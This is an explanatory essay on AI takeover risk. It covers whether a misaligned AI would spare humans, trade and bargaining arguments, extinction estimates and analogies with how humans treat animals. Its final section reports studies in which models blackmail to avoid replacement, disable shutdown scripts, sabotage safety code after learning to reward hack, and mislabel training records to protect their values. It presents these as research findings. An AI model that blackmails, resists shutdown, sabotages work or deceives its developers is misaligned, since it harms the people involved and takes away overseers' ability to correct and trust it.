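Christiano assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people will spend a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calls this a fallacy. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he says, he would eat only peaches rather than devote one per cent of his pantry to apples.

Whether an AI behaved like this shopper would depend on how its preferences changed as its wealth grew. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. Eight billion lives are worth eight million stars to this AI, so it will spare humanity if that means losing fewer than eight million stars. But if the delay from sparing people made it lose a single galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill everyone, even though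 that galaxy may be only a billionth of what it could reach.

Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would use between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive, however much it had. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics think this reflects a human habit of responding too weakly to very large numbers, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Nobody has observed a mind choosing between lives and galaxies, so both sides are extrapolating from human behaviour and theories of rational choice.

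Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website, that even an AI that used resources to preserve people might do so in a way we would not want. Its other preferences would affect how it cared for people, so it might preserve them only after editing them to suit its taste. An AI that wanted people to be free and to get what they want might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or an AI might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

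Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. People survive in several of them, so the examples support the claim that slight caring would not bring a good future more strongly than the claim that it would not prevent extinction. Anyone who hopes that an AI will leave us alone still has to explain why it would care about people as they are, rather than about something it considered an improvement.

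### Trade and comparative advantage

People might also survive by being useful to the AI. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours to get 30 of each alone | Hours to get 30 of each with trade |
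|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. If it trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five. Similarly, a superintelligence that was better than people at every task might gain by leaving them the tasks where its lead was smallest.

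The law of comparative advantage shows that both sides benefit from trade, but not how they divide the benefits, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes, so it doesn't determine how much those people would earn. A reader of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* objected that the law guarantees him work but not enough pay to eat, and the author agreed. The post still argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were by cars, because AI is far from a perfect substitute for them and because the people who own AIs will spend some of their gains on things that people produce. The second reason would not hold after a takeover, since people would no longer control the AIs or the income from them.

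The economics writer Noah Smith has a stronger version of the argument, which *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* sets out and disputes. Smith says there will probably always be a limit on the supply of AI, such as the number of chips factories can make. As long as AI time is scarce, it will make sense to use it on the most valuable tasks and leave other work to people. But an AI that controlled the factories could make more chips, and the chips would need land and energy that people also need. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to demonstrate comparative advantage, but according to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, even he acknowledges that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure human flourishing.

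Suppose the AI could use the land and sunlight that keep one person alive to make goods worth 100 units, and that the person's work is worth 5 units to it. If the person offered all their work in return for food, the AI would gain 5 units and give up 100. An indifferent AI would refuse, and the person would starve despite having a comparative advantage in something.

In this example, the AI also has more to gain from theft than from trade. The person's work can bring it at most 5 units, while taking the land would bring it 100, minus the resources used to take it. Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides survive and keep what they own. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European colonisation of the Americas. The colonists could have traded peacefully, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land.

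### When bargaining would still beat conflict

Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objects that this comparison leaves out the difficulty and risk of taking resources by force. People resist anyone who tries to kill them. An AI that attacked them would also have to overcome the laws and institutions that protect them, and other agents might stop trusting it.

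These losses can make peace the better choice even for an AI that doesn't care about people. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 units to it and trading with them is worth 20. An attack would use up 50 units and have a 60 per cent chance of capturing the resources. The expected value of attacking is 60 − 50 = 10, which is less than the 20 from trading, so the AI should trade. Now suppose it grows powerful enough to be sure of winning while using up only 1 unit. Attacking is then worth 99, and the value of trade no longer protects people. Barnett's objection therefore applies mainly before a takeover, or if no AI ever gains such a large advantage.

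Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine that earlier period in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Suppose, for example, that each side gets 3 units if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A side that attacks therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1 instead of nothing if its opponent attacks. So both sides attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had at peace.

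Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefited both. If those trades were worth another 2 units to each side, mutual peace would be worth 5 to each, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. But each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to, so they would also need some reason to trust each other.

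In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears they may be next if it becomes normal. An AI that owned property would have a reason to defend the legal system that protected that property. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said he would give these rights only to AIs whose desires persisted across different situations, and not to the AI systems that existed then.

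Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted, and people could do neither. So an AI that saw another AI take something from people would not have to conclude that it was next. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they expect that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power anyway.

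Assadi's argument is more convincing if AIs vary widely in strength and none can be sure of staying among the strong. A weaker AI might then oppose any seizure because it could not tell where the stronger ones would stop. But if all the AIs are clearly stronger than all the people, a rule that protects only AIs would be easy to state and would suit everyone with the power to enforce it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

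Greenblatt tried to quantify these considerations. He assumes that AIs take over, and that they did not gain their power by making deals with people and largely honouring them. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years, and considers three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | a further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
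| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% | a further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | about 25% of people die on average, including the extinction cases |

To reach his figure for industrial growth, Greenblatt first estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them. He then puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at 20 per cent. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or competing too fiercely to risk one. They might also never get round to acting on such a tiny priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

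Next, he allows a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. This would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. The chance that people are protected rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent, which leaves a 28 per cent chance that they aren't. He also allows for AIs that don't want rapid industrial growth, and ends with about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

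The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or slightly less after allowing for overlap, and Greenblatt reports about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die on average. Those cases add another 26 per cent (0.75 × 0.35), so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive.

The estimate depends most on the 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have some motivation to spare people. Greenblatt starts from the view that AIs with effectively all power and no such motivation would kill everyone, probably through industrial growth. On that view, the 15 per cent chance of no motivation would alone account for his 15 per cent chance of extinction from this cause. The reader who proposed the example about stars put the chance of even slight caring at 10 to 15 per cent at most. With that figure and the same starting view, the chance of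 extinction rises to at least 85 per cent.

Deaths during the takeover have less effect on the chance of extinction but a large effect on the expected number of deaths. If nobody died in the takeover itself, the chance of extinction would fall to a little under 20 per cent, and expected deaths from half of humanity to about a third.

### More deaths, or a sharper split

Some critics think Greenblatt underestimates those deaths. A commenter on his post argues that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about sabotage, military attack or a rival AI, and that its position would be much simpler if nobody were left to resist. Greenblatt replies that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that gained control gradually might never need it. Another commenter would accept at most a 50 per cent chance that trade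 with others would save people and about a 25 per cent chance that an AI's kindness would, but their own estimates are much lower.

Other critics think a takeover is more likely to kill either few people or everyone than some number in between. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and an AI that had left them alone until then might decide to kill them all. Hospitals, power grids and food supplies can also keep deaths low for a long time and then fail together. An AI would have to care enough about people to take over without bloodshed, but too little to prevent billions of deaths afterwards, and few AIs might fall in that range.

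This argument is less convincing if the AI is already so powerful that resistance doesn't inconvenience it. It could then ruin the planet and keep some people in shelters, as Greenblatt suggests. But his figure for expected deaths is an average, and an average of 50 per cent could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover, or that everyone dies in half of takeovers and nobody dies in the rest.

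All of these figures are judgements, including any calculated by multiplying other estimates, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. A commenter on Soares's essay estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. The commenter later added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability of extinction.

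Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do. He thinks a takeover would leave the survivors without power and make the future much worse, whether it killed 25 per cent of people on average or 90 per cent. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, argues that the difference matters a great deal to the public, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares overstating the danger to telling people that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth.

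## What human treatment of other species shows

Other animals have long lived alongside humans, who are far more capable than they are. Nobody has observed humans in the animals' position, so writers on AI often compare our prospects with those of ants, gorillas, horses or farm animals. They use these comparisons to make different claims, and evidence for one claim may have little bearing on another.

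### What each comparison claims

The anthill example illustrates harm without malice. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* describes the version the physicist Stephen Hawking used in 2015, in which engineers building a dam flood an anthill without caring about or even noticing it. The example doesn't show how often such harm would happen, since most anthills are not near a dam.

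Russell's gorilla example, which Bostrom had also used, is about control. People decide what happens to gorillas in a well-run reserve as much as in a forest that loggers are about to clear. People could treat gorillas very well without giving them any say.

Both writers trace our power over gorillas to our intelligence. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled their fate. Greater intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, or only when combined with language, the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, or other such factors.

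Once cars, lorries and tractors could do the work of horses, people had little reason to breed and feed so many of them, and the number of horses collapsed. Horses had no property or votes to protect them when their labour lost its value. People do have such protections, so the comparison is much closer for people who have lost them.

Livestock show that being useful may not help either. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, but most live short lives in crowded sheds. An AI with a use for people might likewise keep many of them in conditions nobody would choose.

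### Extinctions and threatened species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard record of how close species are to extinction. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the list covered 175,909 species and classed 951 of them as extinct, including 83 that are extinct only in the wild. That is about half of one per cent. The count goes back to 1500, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019).

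A later update, which the Ukrainian outlet TSN reported in *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, lists 50,633 of 180,090 species (28 per cent) as threatened. About 31,000 of the threatened species are plants and fungi.

These totals cover only assessed species. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives percentages only for groups in which scientists have assessed more than 80 per cent of the known species. For such groups, TSN reports that 11 per cent of bird species, 21 per cent of reptiles, 26 per cent of mammals and 41 per cent of amphibians are threatened. A species can also decline for a long time before it counts as threatened. NDTV reported in 2025 that 61 per cent of bird species had falling populations.

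The number of species declared extinct in a year is a poor guide to how many died out that year. According to Expreso's *¿Cuántas especies se extinguieron en el 2025?*, scientists declared 44 species extinct in 2025, but one, the Christmas Island shrew, was last seen in the 1980s. The IUCN warns that the number also rises whenever researchers publish a large study.

Extinction counts also miss most of what people do to other animals. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, nearly all from species in no danger of dying out. They have also taken over much of the land that wild animals used. People now use about half of all land, according to figures from several sources collected in Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and the wildlife populations that researchers monitor have shrunk by an average of 69 per cent since 1970.

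Wild mammals now make up only a few per cent of all mammals by weight, and people and their livestock make up the rest. But mammals are a small part of animal life, and Freitas-Groff estimates that people and domesticated animals make up about 4 per cent of all animal mass. People therefore seem to have displaced nearly all wild mammals but, once insects and fish are counted, very little of animal life. Which comparison is the better guide to our own prospects depends on whether an AI would want the things we use.

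### Protected, ignored and popular species

People also make some effort to save other species. Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports that the number of mature sei whales has grown from around 15,000 in the mid-1970s to around 45,000, after most hunting stopped. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx in the wild by the 1970s. Zoos and governments bred captive animals and released them, and more than 1,200 mature oryx now live in the wild.

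These recoveries are partial. There may still be 50 to 70 per cent fewer sei whales than in 1956. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, but ABC Color reports that it occupies only 0.04 per cent of its former range. People caused enormous losses in all three species, which recovered after some people decided that they mattered. If an AI treated us the same way, humanity would survive, but many people would have died and the rest would live where the AI allowed.

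Pets do better than most animals. Many owners love their dogs, pay for expensive medical care and grieve when the dogs die. But people also decide where a dog lives, whether it breeds and what its descendants will look like. Some breeds suffer from the features people chose for them.

People can endanger even a species they like. The desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa became popular online after a video of its odd call spread widely, which increased demand for the frogs as pets. The IUCN now classes the species as vulnerable, mainly because of diamond mining and energy projects, and lists the pet trade as an added pressure. Probably few of the people who shared the video wished the frog harm. This example makes it easier to take seriously Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI might care about people in a way we would not want.

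Most assessed species are neither protected nor in serious trouble. In July 2026, the Red List classed 91,517 species, or 52 per cent of those assessed, as least concern. Human indifference has so far been fairly harmless to many of these species.

Indifference may not stay harmless. Some snails, mussels and clams live around hot springs on the ocean floor, at depths of up to 5,000 metres, and scientists discovered many of them only about a decade ago. For nearly all of human history, people had no effect on these animals. Then companies became interested in deep-sea minerals, and 125 of the 201 species that scientists have assessed are now at risk of extinction. The threat arose because new technology made the molluscs' habitat worth mining, not because anyone came to dislike them. An indifferent AI that keeps getting more capable would probably become dangerous in the same way, and years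 of peaceful coexistence would not rule this out.

### Freitas-Groff's estimate

Freitas-Groff tried to turn comparisons like these into probabilities. He used reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the one being forecast, much as an insurer predicts a new driver's risk of an accident from the record of other drivers of the same age. One of his classes covers the arrival of a species with abilities its neighbours lack, and he asks what share of the other species it drives to extinction.

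He started with the losses that followed the spread of humans. In case humans are exceptional, he also divided each figure by the number of great apes or primates, because he knew of no other ape or primate that had caused an extinction. He did the same for genera, groups of closely related species.

| Loss attributed to humans | Undivided | Divided among great apes | Divided among primates |
|---|---|---|---|
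| Species of very large animals, after people arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Genera of very large animals, after people arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next century | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

He then added mammals that people had introduced to new places. Each introduced predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it.

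His estimate for the first 50 years after a superhuman AI appears depended on how quickly it would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in that time. If its pace depended on how much computation it did, it could do everything humans have done within the 50 years. He gave some weight to both possibilities. His estimates run from 0 to 67 per cent, with a weighted mean of about 6.7 per cent, although a later table in the document gives 8.2 per cent.

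The mean depends heavily on how Freitas-Groff averages the estimates. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very high estimates, is only about 0.5 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and recommends the results as a starting point for further thought.

Dividing by the number of great apes also turns the figures into an estimate of what to expect from an ape chosen at random, and seven of the eight species never became dominant. The lower figures may be reasonable if we don't know whether an AI will gain power over us. If we assume that it has already taken over, humans are the only relevant ape, and the undivided figure, the extinction of half of all very large animals, is the closer precedent. That figure is also disputed, because researchers still argue about how many of those extinctions were due to a changing climate.

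The comparison is also weak because it treats humanity as a typical species. There are eight billion of us, spread over every continent, so we should be harder to wipe out by accident than a large, slow-breeding animal. But we also use a great deal of land and energy, and we could switch an AI off or build a rival to it, so it would have reasons to give us more attention than we gave most animals.

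Critics might also object that animals died out through hunting and disease, which have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are particular ways in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. He thinks his estimates could be too high, because people may be able to design AI to be safe. But he leans slightly towards thinking them too low, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over us, especially if it can improve itself.

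### Whether loss of control is likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff concludes that an AI is much more likely to gain control of resources than to cause human extinction. Across all his reference classes, which also include asteroids, earlier inventions, governments and faulty products, his average estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 is 0.03 to 4 per cent. His average estimate of the share of current human resources that AI would control is 16 to 26 per cent.

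This gap comes from evidence other than the animal cases, such as the share of resources that governments and companies control, for which he gives a mean of 20 per cent. In the class of newly dominant species, the mean share of resources captured is about 6 per cent, slightly below the 6.7 per cent for extinctions. A share of resources is also not a probability of takeover, because an AI that ran a fifth of the economy might leave people fully in charge.

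A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. If an AI wiped out humanity, people would also have lost control of their future, so loss of control must be at least as likely as extinction. Human treatment of other species suggests that it could be much more likely. People have caused the extinction of only a small share of known species, but they could decide the future of many more, including nearly every large land animal.

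### Why we don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligent AI might trade with people, a common answer is that people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this answer misunderstands ants, which could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for smoke inside walls or carrying glue into tiny cracks.

She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, they might keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs for less than a human cleaner would charge. We can't make this deal because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay, and an ant may not be able to remember an agreement and keep to it. An AI could talk to us, so she concludes that our failure to trade with ants doesn't show that an AI wouldn't trade with us.

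Communication would help even a person with no useful skills. If we could tell ants to leave the kitchen or die, many would presumably leave, which would save us the trouble of killing them. A warning might also have saved the ants on Hawking's building site, though they would still have lost their home. An AI could give people that kind of warning.

Commenters on Grace's essay pointed out that we rarely trade even with animals we can communicate with. A dog understands rewards, but people own it and decide what it gets. When an animal is uncooperative, people breed a more obedient kind or use a different species. One commenter added that we would trade with ants only if we couldn't build something that did the same work with fewer resources. Grace accepts that AI systems may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can still do things we can't. Her argument is therefore strongest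 for a period when AI is powerful but still needs us. After that, it faces the same difficulty as the argument from comparative advantage, which is that keeping us alive may use more resources than our work is worth.

### Whether most relations between species are peaceful

A broader reply is that the gloomy comparisons leave out most of nature. Species with different interests often help, avoid or ignore one another. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because they catch rodents more easily when the monkeys are around. People protect bees because crops need pollinating, swim away from jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and ignore most plankton. Supporters of this view conclude that an AI with different goals would probably treat us in one of these ways.

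They also deny that greater ability makes destruction more likely. A more capable AI would find it easier to wipe people out, but it would also find it easier to avoid them or work with them, so we can't tell from its ability alone which it would choose.

That is correct, but ability does not affect every option equally. The case for avoiding a fight, like Barnett's case for bargaining, gets weaker as the gap in power grows. Bees are safe partly because pollination is hard to replace, and better technology could make it easier to replace. The wolves and monkeys are a poor guide because neither is vastly more powerful than the other.

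Counting peaceful relationships can also mislead, because most pairs of species never want the same thing. House building doesn't threaten plankton, because nobody builds houses in the open ocean. But people live on land an AI could use, and they control power stations and chip factories it would want early on. They are more like the animals that lived where people wanted to farm, log or mine, which have done much worse. Supporters of the peaceful view accept that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species.

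They also count domestication as a peaceful outcome and suggest that people might flourish under it, as pet cats do. People would then avoid extinction but would still be disempowered.

### What obedient humans could do for ants

All these comparisons concern a stronger species that has its own plans. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if the stronger species were trying to serve the weaker one. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who follow different rules.

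| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help only with tasks ants understand | They kill anteaters and build bridges, but never study disease, and colonies die out |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
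| Give information, but never act | They can warn ants about predators, but can't explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal |
| Do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that must stay on Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans guesses, and plans to send ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

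The anteater farms are a case of reward misspecification, like the tomato agent with a bucket over its head. People can see at once what went wrong with the tomato agent, but the ants have no concept of a farm and could never find out what was happening to them. In most of the other memoirs, the humans do as they are told and the ants still die of a disease that the humans could have cured.

Conitzer argues that the concepts of whoever gives instructions limit how good those instructions can be. The ants can stay in charge and miss most of the help humans could give, or they can let humans, who understand more, make the decisions. The council tries to avoid this choice by working out what better-informed ants would want, but an ant that understood spaceflight would be so different from a real ant that the question may have no answer.

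Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison fails in some respects, since we will have created AI, whereas ants did not create us. The size of the gap in intelligence matters even more. An AI that was only somewhat more intelligent than us would not leave us in the ants' position, because people can learn new concepts and a patient AI could explain a great deal to them. He thinks many alignment researchers may have this more modest kind of system in mind. For such a system, his memoirs are a much weaker reason for pessimism.

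### How far AI resembles us

Humans build AI systems, whereas gorillas had no part in making humans, and this is the most hopeful difference between the two cases. Developers can try to choose a system's motives, test it before it becomes powerful and correct it if it turns out badly. They also train many systems on human writing, which is full of concern for human life, while gorillas had no comparable influence on human culture.

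However, human writing is not entirely reassuring as training material. A system that learned from it how the strong treat the weak would find both arguments for animal welfare and advice on running a slaughterhouse.

An AI would also lack some of the motives that led people to harm animals. It would not need meat or want fur or ivory for itself, so some of the worst things people do to animals have no obvious counterpart in what an indifferent AI would do to us. Clearing land and changing the climate do have counterparts, because machines also need space and energy.

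Other differences suggest that the human record is too optimistic a guide to how an AI would treat us. Human sympathy probably grew out of the need to care for helpless children and get along with a group, and we extend some of it to animals, especially those that remind us of babies. An AI does not have this evolutionary history. It might pick up something like sympathy from its training, as Christiano thinks possible, but the fact that some people love animals doesn't show that it would.

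People are also animals, and this has protected other species more than kindness has. We need breathable air, fresh water and moderate temperatures, so even selfish people have a reason to keep the planet livable. Most other species need these conditions too, so they benefit without anyone intending it. An AI would not share these needs, so it could do animals far more harm than we do even if it gave them as much thought.

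The percentages from Freitas-Groff's species class don't establish how likely human extinction is. They average over species in very different situations, and some differences between AI and humans suggest lower figures while others suggest higher ones.

The comparison is much better evidence about what happens to the weaker side once the other is dominant. Hawking's engineers are imaginary, but people are endangering real deep-sea molluscs without bearing them any ill will. The gorillas' loss of control is just as well established, and human kindness has not reversed it. Anyone who expects people to keep a say in what happens alongside a far more powerful AI has to rely on something the animals lacked, such as the ability to shape the AI's goals beforehand or to bargain with it while it still needs them.

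## What tests and incidents with present AI systems show

Developers already try to shape the goals of AI systems before releasing them, and there is now a good deal of evidence about how well they succeed. When Thorstad tested GPT-4o on Russell's cancer example, the model could only talk. In other tests, researchers gave language models email accounts, code or company files so that they could act, and set up situations in which good behaviour got in the way of a task. In 2026, models also broke into the computer systems of real organisations while being tested.

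In judging this evidence, it helps to ask whether the system set people's interests aside to reach a goal, and whether that goal was a stable one of its own that it would pursue in other tasks and under other instructions. A system that harms people only to finish its assigned task is dangerous, but clearer instructions might stop it, and it has little reason to seek power once the task is over.

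### Blackmail in an imaginary company

The best-known test comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Nolan (2025) described it in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read the internal emails. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or threatening to expose the affair.

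In Anthropic's tests of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when the executive planned to replace the model and had aims that conflicted with the model's goal.

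The models clearly set a person's interests aside, though the person was fictional. Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and pointed out that real workplaces usually offer better options than failure or harm. The percentages measure how often a model chooses blackmail once it is in this position, and models may almost never be in it. If one office task in a million put a model there, a 96 per cent rate would lead to about one blackmail attempt per million tasks, or nearly a thousand a year if agents carried out a billion tasks annually.

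It is less clear whose goal the models were pursuing, because tests like this often supply the goal in the instructions. Unclear instructions can also make a model's tendency to preserve itself look stronger than it is. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, but did so much less often when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

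### Role-play and the effect of training

Critics of the blackmail test suspected that the models were playing the villain in a story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from inside Anthropic. It considers three explanations for the blackmail: Claude's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve Claude's abilities, or the safety training might have left a gap.

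They concluded that a gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training at the time consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools to act with. When it could act, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

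This makes it less likely that a lasting wish to survive explains the behavior. That would not reassure a real engineer much, because the harm is the same if the AI is only playing a part, as The Next Web (2026) observed.

Kutasov and colleagues tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved across three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

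| Extra training | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

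The advice examples were the most surprising success, because in them a person faces the temptation and the AI only discusses it. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave), also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent.

If the blackmail had come from a fixed drive to survive, it would be surprising if training on advice about other people's dilemmas removed it. The result is consistent with instrumental convergence, since an agent that cares enough about the engineer has a reason not to blackmail them. But it counts against the idea that training can't affect how a capable system treats people who stand in its way.

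The Next Web reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this evaluation. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence because Anthropic trained both models on imitations of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Anthropic didn't train the later models on the imitations, so their zeros are better evidence. But their training data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which had been public since 2025, whereas Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before the test became public.

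### Bad behaviour that spreads from cheating

Training can also make a system worse in ways nobody intended. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned reward hacking, the kind of cheating that the tomato agent learned, and then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

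When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. A model can therefore chase a score without coming to disregard people. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour seems to have depended on whether the model learned to associate its cheating with wrongdoing.

### Whether models have values of their own

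A system with stable goals should make consistent choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. The method yields exchange rates. If a model is indifferent between saving one person in country A and ten in country B, it values a life in A ten times as highly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models had coherent value systems and were not just repeating biases in their training data. In some cases, the models valued themselves above people.

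Like GPT-4o's refusal, these choices don't require the model to give anything up, and it might choose differently if the question were worded differently. An experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because the models had been told, and may have believed, that their choices would have consequences.

Researchers showed models 18 records of an AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions would have helped with mass surveillance, others with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The model had to label each AI as compliant or non-compliant with its instructions, and the right answer was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt warned that developers would use records with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train away the refusals.

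Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning, so that the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, its error rate fell to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74 to 3 per cent. The records and the right answer had not changed, so the models were mislabelling the records largely because of the effect the labels would have. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 once described the honest label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did".

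Few results come closer than this one to showing a present AI system protecting its values, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But it is weak support for the claim that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to human interests, because the models deceived their developers out of concern for others, and many of their refusals protected people from surveillance.

The results depended heavily on wording. When Lynch and colleagues stated explicitly that any refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate dropped from 86 to 7 per cent, and in three quarters of cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to. When they kept the original definition and added an official option to decline, some Claude models still chose the false label, including Sonnet 4.6, which did so 27 per cent of the time. Models from other developers made far fewer errors in the first version, but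 the records contained refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude.

### Secret sabotage and harmful obedience

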